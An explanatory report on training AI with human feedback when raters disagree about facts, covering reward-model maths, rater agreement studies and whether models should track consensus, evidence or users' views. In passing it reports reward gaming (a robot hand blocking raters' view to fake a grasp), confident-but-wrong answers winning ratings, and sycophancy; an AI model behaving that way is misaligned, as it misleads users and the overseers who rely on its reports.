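# Training AI on human feedback when people disagree about facts

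## How human feedback trains a model and where factual disagreement enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers pay or invite people, called raters, to compare two answers to the same question. They record which answer each rater prefers and adjust the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. The method became famous with ChatGPT, a chatbot OpenAI released in 2022, and most developers of large language models have used some form of it since.

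Raters often disagree about tone and length, and they also disagree about what is true. Training still has to produce a single model, which may not give accurate answers to the questions that divided its raters.

### From web text to a model that answers questions

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which developers run a neural network over a huge body of writing, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The resulting base model holds a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name and then ran on into governors, senators and calendar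 trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other later training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, and stopped. The fact was already there after pretraining, and the later training changed how the model used it.

Most later recipes descend from the one that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used at OpenAI to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate. That gave a starting model which could follow instructions. RLHF proper then took three steps:

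1. *Collect choices.* The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each pair is a record that a rater put one answer above another, and a collection of such records is called preference data.
2. *Fit a reward model.* The team took a second language model, replaced its last layer so that it output a single number for any prompt and answer, and trained it to give higher numbers to the answers that the contractors had preferred. The reward model stands in for the raters, who could not judge every answer that the next step generates.
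3. *Adjust the language model.* The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The third step also needs a brake. A reward model is only an approximation fitted to a limited set of answers, and a language model that chases its score too hard can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, training maximises

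average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. A large β makes the penalty cheap and lets the model pursue reward further from its starting point. (Lambert and Ouyang and colleagues put β in front of the penalty instead, so in their formulas a large β holds the model back.)

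Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks that required using only a supplied text, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They also gave more truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false answers, though the improvement was "small but significant". So training on preferences can make a model more accurate, at least where raters can tell a made-up claim from a supported one.

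Raters can prefer an answer without thinking it true, though, so preference data is not a record of their factual beliefs. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Lambert adds that the preferred answer is often incorrect but better than the alternative, perhaps because it was clearer or less wrong.

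RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correct answers directly, without a rater. AI systems also supply many of the preferences that people once did. Lambert estimates that each one costs less than a cent, compared with a dollar or more for a human judgement. Neither change helps much with disputed facts, because no program can settle them and an AI judge makes errors of its own. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI preference data have low noise and high bias, so an AI judge tends to repeat the same mistake.

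### How choices become scores

A rater's choice is a yes or a no, and the reward model has to output a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians developed for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score, r, and ties the chance that a rater prefers A to B to the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

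If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A leads by 1, it is 73%; by 2, 88%; by 3, 95%. The formula also runs backwards, and this is how training uses it. When a known share of raters prefers A, the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of the odds:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B)

Only the difference counts. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, so no particular level of reward marks an answer as correct.

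Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to lower its average loss over the preference data. The loss for each record is −ln P(the rater's actual choice). It is 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 when the answer the rater chose leads by two points, and 2.13 when the answer the rater rejected leads by two points. Lowering the average loss pushes the predicted probabilities towards the observed shares of choices. The calculation doesn't include whether the answers are true, so their truth can affect the reward only by affecting what raters choose.

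### Where disagreement drops out of the record

Information about disagreement is first lost when the comparisons are collected. Ouyang and colleagues report that, because of cost, a single contractor judged most of their comparisons. With one judgement per pair, a question everyone agrees on looks the same as one that divides people evenly. When they measured agreement separately, two contractors agreed about 73% of the time. If raters had split in the same proportion on every pair, that split would have been about 84 to 16. More likely, they were nearly unanimous on some pairs and almost evenly divided on others.

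Other early projects found less agreement. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters picked the best of four texts. The researchers' picks matched theirs 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, where chance would give 25%.

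Some datasets collect several judgements per pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two of them in *Diverging Preferences*: MultiPref, with four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. They note, however, that the standard practice is to reduce these judgements to the majority's choice before training. The training data then records a narrow majority and a unanimous one in the same way.

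The reward models they trained show the effect. One kind, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model, predicts each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale. Fitted to aggregated HelpSteer2 labels, it put its favoured answer 1.57 points ahead on average where no rater had rejected the majority's choice. Where raters diverged, the lead was still 1.22 points, and where some raters strongly preferred one answer and some strongly preferred the other, it was 1.34. Feeding in every individual judgement in place of the majority label did not cure the problem: the models still separated divided pairs poorly from agreed ones. (Much of that disagreement concerned style rather than fact, which the next section takes up.)

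Even with perfect records, the Bradley–Terry formula would still rest on an assumption. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states it formally: there is one reward function, the same for everybody, with which the formula gives the right probability for every prompt and every pair of answers. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) write in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF methods take human choices to reflect a "ground-truth reward function" up to noise. This view treats raters as interchangeable and a dissenting choice as a measurement error.

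Two groups of 100 people can split about 60–40 between answers A and B for different reasons. In one, everyone is unsure and has a 60% chance of picking A each time. In the other, 60 people are certain of A and 40 are certain of B. The tallies are about the same, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both groups the same difference in reward. A developer would want to treat them very differently, because the second group contains two camps, each with reasons that someone could examine. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the types of rater in a dataset, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

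The assumption of one true reward partly holds for questions of fact, which usually have one correct answer, unlike questions about the best prose style. But the fitted reward is whatever best predicts the raters' choices, so it favours the correct answer only if the raters' errors mostly cancel out. There is good reason to expect that they often will not. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out that raters' mistakes can be correlated, and list common misconceptions among the things that lower the quality of raters' judgements. They also note that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, which can raise their ratings.

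### Three meanings of "converge"

"Converging" on accurate answers when training on disputed feedback can mean three different things: the raters come to agree with one another, the model comes to give the same answer nearly every time, or the answer it gives is true.

Training can settle on a behaviour that satisfies raters but doesn't accomplish the task. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which raters watched two-dimensional images of a robotic hand in a three-dimensional scene and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move into the line of sight between the viewer and the object instead of reaching for the object. The raters approved because the two movements looked the same in the images. More careful raters would not have helped, because the images did not contain the information they needed.

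The same can happen when raters judge written statements. Suppose every rater wrongly believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. They will agree completely, the reward model will fit their choices almost perfectly, and training will produce a model that repeats the error.

Agreement among raters also depends on whom a developer hires. Ouyang and colleagues chose their contractors partly for how often they agreed with the researchers on a test task, which could have raised agreement among the contractors. It probably did not raise it much, because a second group hired without this screening agreed among themselves slightly more often, about 77% of the time. Neither group's agreement rate measures how often its raters were right.

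A good score from the same raters who trained a model does not show that its answers are true either. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns that such a test shows that the model fits the raters' judgements, not that those judgements capture what the developers care about. Showing that an answer is true takes evidence from outside the raters, the reward model and the language model.

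### A question that splits raters 60 to 40

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A developer shows 100 raters the same factual question with two answers, A and B. The answers are equally long, clear and polite, and differ only in the factual claim they make. Sixty raters choose A and 40 choose B. B is true, but the developer does not know that.

If the developer keeps all 100 choices, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A, the false answer, a lead of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. This lead accurately summarises the raters' choices.

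If the developer keeps only the majority label, the record contains only a win for A, so the odds become 100 to 0. The formula then gives no finite lead, because a larger lead for A always fits the record slightly better. In practice, the lead stops growing when training ends or when other examples in the data favor a smaller one.

If the developer can afford only one rater per question, there is a 60% chance that the rater chooses A, the false answer, and a 40% chance that the rater chooses B. Over 1,000 such questions, raters would choose the false answer about 600 times and the true one about 400 times. Two raters drawn at random from such a group would agree only 52% of the time, but the developer wouldn't see this disagreement with only one rater per question.

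Later sections return to these 100 raters to discuss whether the 40 can be identified as better informed, whether help with the evidence would change the minds of the other 60, and what happens when a language model is optimised against a lead as small as 0.41.

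## Finding out what the raters disagree about

When raters split 60–40 between two answers, they may hold opposite beliefs about the facts. The split may also come from raters who liked a numbered list, understood the question differently, or would choose the other answer if asked again next week. A developer who wants accurate answers has to tell these cases apart, because evidence can settle a disagreement over beliefs but not one over formatting.

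*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, divides the causes into the material, the task and the raters. For a developer it is more useful to divide disagreements by what to do about them. That gives five kinds, which four checks can separate:

| Kind of disagreement | Check | Result that points to it | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Ask about the bare claim | The split shrinks or vanishes | Use the choice as evidence about style only |
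| A rater's own inconsistency | Repeat the item some days later | The rater changes sides | Set the choice aside or count it for less |
| Ambiguous question | Reword the question, once for each reading | Raters agree on each version | Fix the question, or have the model answer both readings |
| Value | Ask for reasons and sources | Raters accept the same facts and weigh them differently | Treat it as a policy choice, which more evidence won't settle |
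| Fact | Ask for reasons and sources | Raters believe different things or trust different sources | Show each side the other's evidence and look for independent evidence |

### Running the checks

A bare claim is a single factual statement taken out of the answer that contained it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) split AI answers to questions about misleading stories from Japanese social media into 1,913 such claims. Three professional raters judged whether web pages from a fixed list of sources, such as government bodies and newspapers, supported or refuted each claim as of a stated date, since the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time. Opinions and other statements that cannot be true or false had a separate label, which the raters gave to 9% of the claims. Two more raters then relabelled 50 claims using the passages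 behind the original judgements, and all the labels matched for 94% of them. The work cost about $7.50 per claim, so a developer could probably afford it for a sample of disputed answers but not for a whole preference dataset.

The separate label for opinions is useful. *VISTA* (2025) relabelled dialogues from existing benchmarks and changed the original labels in 26% of turns. The earlier raters had often confused opinions and hedged remarks, which nobody can verify, with factually correct statements.

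Giving raters the same item twice shows how reliable a single choice is. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters compared two chatbot answers, one of which drew on stored information about the rater. Ten raters returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. These were mostly matters of taste, and factual beliefs may be steadier. Consistent answers show only that a rater holds a belief, which may still be false.

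Rewording a question can reveal that raters interpreted it differently. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. One rater may date it to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. If the question specifies which event it means, they no longer disagree.

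The frequency of such cases is harder to estimate. Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysian raters mark answers as acceptable or not, with three answers and three raters for each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers. But the raters accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern on about 80% of the prompts, so the 79% figure is weak evidence that the prompts had several valid readings. The raters' written reasons are better evidence because they can show which reading a rater had in mind.

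The format of the task can also cause disagreement. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers, with two students judging each pair. Each student scored the answers separately and, at another time, chose between them. The students mostly disagreed about different pairs in the two formats, with a correlation of only 0.2. A developer who finds disagreement in one format should try the other before concluding that the question is contentious.

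Asking raters for reasons and sources separates disagreements about facts from disagreements about values, and also catches oversights. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), raters marked phrases in which a model challenged or affirmed a user's mistake. When they disagreed, one rater had often just missed a phrase and later agreed that it counted. Asking raters how sure they are also helps. In *VeriTrail* (2025), raters judged whether a set of articles supported an AI system's claims. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.68 on claims where nobody reported being unsure and 0.38 on claims where somebody did.

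### One disputed answer, check by check

Suppose 100 raters compare two chatbot answers to the question "Does sugar make children hyperactive?" One answer says yes, confidently, in a tidy list. The other says no, in a hedged paragraph. The answers differ in tone and format as well as in their factual claim, unlike those in the earlier 60–40 example. Seventy raters prefer the "yes" answer and 30 prefer the "no" answer.

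1. *Ask about the bare claim.* The developer shows the raters one sentence, "Eating sugar makes children hyperactive", and asks whether it is true. Now 58 say yes and 42 say no. At least 12 raters had therefore preferred an answer whose main claim they thought was false.
2. *Repeat it.* A week later, 50 of the 58 and 38 of the 42 give the same reply. The developer sets aside the 12 who changed sides.
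3. *Reword it.* "Hyperactive" could mean boisterous for an hour or two, or it could mean a lasting disorder. When the developer asks only about the hours after eating sugar, five of the 38 switch to yes, because they had been thinking of the disorder. The split is now 55 to 33.
4. *Ask for reasons and sources.* Ten of the 55 explain that parents ought to hear that sugar is harmful, whatever it does to behaviour. That is a view about what to tell people. The other 45 mostly describe birthday parties. The 33 mostly mention trials in which neither the children nor their parents knew who had eaten sugar.

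A 70–30 preference has turned into a 45–33 split in belief. The developer also knows to check next whether those trials exist and what they found.

### How much of the recorded disagreement is about facts

In the preference datasets that researchers have examined most closely, few disagreements would still count as disputes of fact after all four checks. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By that measure, raters diverged on 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2, or over 30% of the two combined.

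The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length and level of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and format in 20% and 32%. Underspecified prompts played a part in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. Where there were errors, Zhang and colleagues suggest that some raters missed them or minded them less than others did, which is different from holding opposite beliefs.

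Raters are also often inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot replies, 20% of paired scores from the same rater for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. One rater scored the same routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated the harmfulness of prompts, 17% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points although the two prompts meant the same thing.

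When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent raters had not just added noise that cancels out. The more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful by 13 points on average. It doesn't follow that the new verdicts are better. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the measure itself may favour severe raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. (A later section discusses weighting raters by their reliability.)

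Asking raters the same question again cannot reveal that they understand a scale differently if each applies it consistently. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case. Three certified psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then independently scored 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages on eight scales. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the responses rather than between the raters. Agreement was poor (below 0.40) on every scale. It was highest for active listening (0.295) and lowest for boundaries, or how clearly a response stated the limits of AI (0.087). Correctness, or conformity with clinical evidence, reached 0.204.

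Interviews explained the result for boundaries. One psychiatrist had given 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5, because a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another required only that a response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The two could agree on every fact about a response and still score it differently. The figure for correctness is harder to interpret. It may be low because the psychiatrists read the clinical evidence differently, or because the responses were all of similar quality, which also lowers an intraclass correlation.

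These datasets contain few cases in which raters understood a question the same way but held opposite beliefs about the facts, so a developer has good reason not to assume that a disagreement is about facts. The datasets can't show how often people would disagree about vaccine risks or crime rates, or how often the majority would be right.

Fact-checking data only partly fill this gap. In *VeriTrail*, raters chose "conflicting evidence with no clear resolution" for just 1.6% of their labels, and raters in the relabelling by Niwa and colleagues agreed almost completely. But in both projects the researchers supplied the documents that raters worked from. People who disagree about facts often disagree about which documents to trust, and these designs can capture little of that disagreement.

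### Why an overall preference is a poor measure of accuracy

Raters may prefer one answer even when another is clearly more accurate. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by AI models, and another group to mark ten kinds of error in them. They estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect.

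Asking directly about factual errors did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, hidden instructions made models answer either authoritatively or cautiously. The researchers checked a sample of the answers carefully themselves and compared their results with those of the crowdworkers:

| Tone of the answers | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
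| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages are rough because their sample was small, but this gap is too wide to be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that seems to suggest otherwise: raters' scores for an answer's correctness agree almost perfectly with their scores for its overall quality. This could mean that raters care a great deal about correctness, or that a good impression raises both scores. Hosking and colleagues have evidence for the second explanation. When they showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question, the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in it, even though an off-topic statement can still be true. This is a good reason to check a claim separately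 from the answer it appears in.

AI judges can have the same weakness. Niwa and colleagues asked LLM-jp-4, a Japanese model, to judge single claims using the passages needed to check them, and it labelled 54% of the claims as supported. When they added the original question and the full answer, the share rose to 93%, even though they had told the model to judge only the claim. The two commercial models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5, were much less affected.

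More recent studies find that preferences carry some information about accuracy, but not enough to replace checking it directly. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters compared final answers from two versions of an AI assistant. They called 39 of 96 comparisons a tie. In the other 57, they preferred the answer that an AI judge had scored as more correct 41 times, or 72%. The sample is small, and the AI judge could be wrong too. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) compared a person and an AI system at spotting and correcting ableist language. When judging individual sentences, participants agreed with the person and the AI about equally often, but 44% preferred the AI's work overall and 23% preferred the person's. The researchers attributed the difference to style and structure.

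A reward model can widen the gap between what raters prefer and what is accurate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models on answers that differed in a single feature, such as vagueness or jargon. The reward models favoured the vague and jargon-filled versions more often than people did. Training on overall preferences may therefore produce a model that is vaguer than the raters would like.

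### Predicting where raters will split

Since the checks are expensive, it would help to know in advance which answers need them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could tell pairs of answers that divided raters from pairs they agreed on. Guessing would score 50%, and ordinary Bradley–Terry models scored between 44% and 49%, so they are no use for this. Models that predicted a spread of rewards for each answer, instead of a single number, did better. The best reached about 62% on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2, so they would still miss many divided pairs.

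Asking a language model directly how much raters will disagree works better for some subjects than others. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, had models of many sizes estimate what share of raters would give a particular label, then compared the disagreement these estimates implied with the real disagreement. The best correlation was 0.46 for hate speech and 0.23 for preferences between chatbot answers. A much smaller model, trained on thousands of human labels, reached 0.55 on hate speech but close to zero on chatbot preferences.

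Training models to reason towards checkable answers made them worse at this on the items where raters disagreed most. On those items, they beat otherwise similar models in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that those from the reasoning-trained models were mostly based on the assumption that everyone would apply the rating guidelines the same way. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

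Predicting that raters will disagree also doesn't show what they will disagree about. Zhang and colleagues used one of their better models to pick the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a collection of real user requests. In 21 of them the dispute was over whether the model should comply or refuse, and eight were underspecified. A developer looking for factual disputes would still have to run the checks on each flagged answer.

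## Choosing what the model should track: consensus, evidence or the user's view

The checks in the last section left 45 raters who believed that sugar makes children hyperactive and 33 who did not. The developer still had to check whether the trials that the 33 mentioned exist, and they do. In a 1995 review, Mark Wolraich and colleagues pooled 23 trials in which neither the children, their parents nor the research staff knew who had eaten sugar. They found no effect on behaviour or cognitive performance, though they could not rule out a small effect, or an effect on some children.

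That doesn't settle which answer the model should give. The developer could want the answer most people believe, the answer the trials support, or the answer that fits the views of the parent who is asking. A developer who never considers the choice will still train the model towards one of these, depending on who supplies the ratings.

### Three targets and one question

For any factual claim, such as "eating sugar makes children hyperactive", the targets are:

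- *The consensus target.* The model tracks the share of some group that believes the claim, and asserts it if most of them do. The group could be the general public or the specialists in a field.
- *The evidence target.* The model's confidence in the claim should equal P(claim | evidence), the probability of the claim given all the available evidence.
- *The user target.* The model tracks how likely this particular user thinks the claim is, or gives whichever answer this user would like best.

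| Target | Answer to "Does sugar make children hyperactive?" | Ratings that push a model this way |
|---|---|---|
| Lay consensus | Yes | Choices by ordinary raters |
| Expert consensus | No | Choices by specialists |
| Evidence | Very probably not, though a small effect is possible | Checks of each claim against trials and other sources |
| User | Yes to a parent who believes it, no to a parent who doesn't | Approval from the person who asked |

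Consensus and evidence are easy to confuse because both can be expressed as a percentage. Of the 78 raters, 58% believed the claim, but that does not make it 58% likely to be true. If all 78 had thought it slightly more likely than not, the share of believers would have been 100%, even though nobody was sure. Ordinary RLHF uses the share of believers, so fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these 78 choices would give the false answer a lead of ln(45/33), or about 0.31.

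The evidence target also differs from the truth, because evidence can mislead and even a model that weighs it perfectly will sometimes be wrong. The target can still help the model make fewer errors and be less confident when it has less evidence.

### When agreement is itself evidence

Lay consensus is a sensible target for some questions, such as what a word means or whether a remark sounds rude, because the answers depend on how people use and interpret language. Using consensus also means a company doesn't have to decide for itself what is true. OpenAI used something like it when revising its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave. Participants ranked four answers to a prompt, and the company looked for preferences shared across the group. That seems a reasonable way to choose rules of conduct, which depend partly on values, but it can't show whether sugar affects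 behaviour.

One objection to following consensus is that most people can be wrong, as they apparently are about sugar. A defender of consensus can reply that the developer should ask specialists, who have usually seen more of the evidence than anyone else. A layperson who defers to them will therefore do better than one who reads a few studies and makes up their own mind. A model has read far more than a layperson, but it may still lack a specialist's knowledge of how a field's measurements go wrong.

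A consensus among specialists can also be wrong. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Two Australians, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, found a bacterium in their patients' stomachs and argued in 1984 that it was a likely cause. Trials over the next few years supported them, but a panel at the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics for infected ulcer patients until 1994. A model that tracked expert consensus would have given the old answer for most of that decade, while one that tracked the evidence would have changed its answer gradually as the trials came in.

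Cases like this are famous partly because they are unusual. Most people who reject an expert consensus are mistaken, and a model that sided with every lone dissenter would be much less accurate than one that never did. So the ulcer case shows that a model should treat expert agreement as evidence to be weighed with the rest, not that it should ignore experts.

The less likely experts would have been to agree on a claim if it were false, the more their agreement should count. Suppose a claim starts out as likely as not, and three experts who are each right 80% of the time endorse it. Each endorsement is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the experts worked separately, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of about 98%. If the second and third just repeated the first, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. If all three would have endorsed the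 claim whether or not it was true, because they would have been fired for dissenting, the model should give their agreement no weight.

*Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (Alvin Goldman, 2001) describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. However many followers agree, they add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. Similarly, ten thousand web pages in a model's training text that say sugar makes children hyperactive may all go back to a handful of original sources, so counting pages would badly overstate the support for the claim.

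### Who weighs the evidence

Tracking the evidence is the only one of the three options that aims directly at accuracy. It lets a model correct a popular mistake or say that nobody knows the answer. But someone has to decide which trials were well run, which sources to trust and how far a result in one group of children applies to another. Critics can fairly complain that "the evidence" means the developer's opinion if the developer decides, or whatever views the model's training happened to favour if the model decides.

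I don't think any reply makes this objection go away, but there are ways to check a weigher without already knowing the answer to the disputed question:

- *Questions with known answers.* The developer can mix in anchor questions, whose answers it knows independently of the raters, and see how often the weigher gets them right.
- *Calibration.* Of 200 claims that a weigher calls 80% likely, about 160 should turn out to be true. If only 120 do, the weigher is overconfident. Forecasts suit this well because nobody knows the answer when the weigher commits to a number.
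- *Reversed results.* The developer can show the weigher two descriptions of a study with the same methods and opposite findings. A weigher who finds fault only with the unwelcome version is judging the conclusion.
- *Open reasons.* If the weigher lists its sources and the steps of its argument, people in either camp can look for mistakes.

These checks work best when the answer eventually becomes known. They are weaker for questions like the long-run effect of a tax reform, where good evidence may never emerge and a weigher's record on simpler questions may not predict accuracy on harder ones. On such questions, a model trained to track the evidence should give an intermediate probability, which a developer can defend more easily than a confident answer either way.

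### What a user can reasonably choose

One reason to track the user's view is to respect their autonomy. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) described forming opinions as a core part of human autonomy and told its models not to steer users towards conclusions. Users also know things a model doesn't, such as what they already understand, which considerations matter to them and what they need the answer for.

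Sometimes the user's question also sets the framework for the answer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the developer Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of a user asking what a tarot card means. Claude can explain the card's meaning within the practice of tarot without endorsing tarot, because the context makes clear that Claude is answering within that practice and the user can still ask whether the cards predict anything.

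The trouble comes when the user's view decides the factual claim itself. One parent hears that sugar makes children hyperactive, another hears that it doesn't, and at least one of them has a false answer. If users resembled the 78 raters, a model that agreed with each of them would mislead 58%, and they would be exactly the people who needed correcting. The other 42% would learn nothing either. An answer that always matches what the user already believes is just as likely to come out when the belief is false as when it is true, so it carries no information. (A later section covers how reward training produces this behaviour, called sycophancy.)

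Someone who wants the model to track the user's view can concede that its factual claims shouldn't change with the user, and still have it adapt nearly everything else, including the length of the answer, the vocabulary, the examples and which considerations come first. The model can also separate the fact from the decision. It can tell a parent that sugar probably won't make the children wild, but that a parent who worries about their teeth may still want to limit it. This respects the parent's autonomy better than agreeing would, since nobody can choose well on the basis of a false claim. A model that tracks the evidence should also give that evidence and leave people room to disagree, even where it is confident, because it talks with millions of them.

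### When equally informed people disagree

Suppose two review panels with equally good records read the same trials and reach opposite conclusions. The panelists are what philosophers call epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are about equally likely to judge it correctly. Philosophers disagree about whether learning that a peer disagrees with you should make you less confident.

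Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), argues that learning that an equally good judge disagrees with you should change how confident you are. Suppose two equally good judges watch a horse race, and one becomes confident that horse A won while the other becomes confident that horse B did. On Elga's "equal weight view", each should now think the other is as likely to be right. More generally, your confidence should match the probability you would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right if a disagreement like this one arose. Elga argues that the alternative is absurd, because judges who favoured their own verdicts each time could conclude after enough disagreements that they had better eyesight than the other judge, without ever checking which horse won.

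David Christensen reaches a similar view in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). In his example, two friends with equally good track records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other calculates $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident. Neither can dismiss the other by pointing to their own calculation, because that is what they disagree about. They would need a separate reason, such as the friend giving an answer of $450 when the whole bill is less than that.

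Thomas Kelly argues against the equal weight view, which gives a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), Kelly argues that someone who has judged the evidence correctly doesn't have to change their mind just because someone who has misjudged it disagrees. *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) gives more weight to other people's opinions, but adds them to the original evidence rather than replacing it. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 30% likely, but two people misread it and give it 70% and 90%. If they both move to 80%, they have followed the equal weight view but are still far from what the evidence supports. Christensen later replied that moving towards a peer is the right response to disagreement, but was never meant to correct an earlier bad judgement.

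Elga's equal weight view and Kelly's view often lead to the same result for a model that has read both sides. Most of the raters who blamed sugar had not read the trials, so they are not the model's peers on this question, and neither Elga nor Kelly would have the model move far towards the raters' opinion. The two views differ when the opponents are the two review panels. If the model judges the claim 80% likely from its own reading and an equally reliable panel puts it at 20%, the equal weight view would bring the model to about 50%. On Kelly's view, the model should stay closer to 80% if it read the evidence correctly, and move most of the way to 20% if it didn't.

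Kelly's advice is hard to train on because the model's confidence doesn't show whether it read the evidence correctly. Elga's rule relies on track records, which a developer can measure. If the model and the panel gave opposite answers to 200 anchor questions and the model was right on 140, it should be about 70% confident in its own answer when they next disagree about a similar question. This makes Elga's rule the better starting point, provided that the anchor questions resemble the disputed ones. The rule also lets a model with a better record keep its own answer more often.

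Political disputes make it harder to decide who counts as a peer. Elga discusses two people at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about many related questions, so each has reason to think the other unreliable on the whole subject, and the equal weight view doesn't require either to give way. This is welcome for people because it lets them keep their convictions, but it is risky for a model. If training first tilts the model towards one camp, it could use that camp's other beliefs to dismiss everyone in the opposing camp. A developer can reduce the risk by judging people's reliability only on questions outside the dispute.

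### Reporting a dispute without false balance

False balance, a term from criticism of journalism, means presenting two sides as equally supported when they aren't. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied 636 articles about global warming that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it, although climate scientists had largely accepted a human contribution by then.

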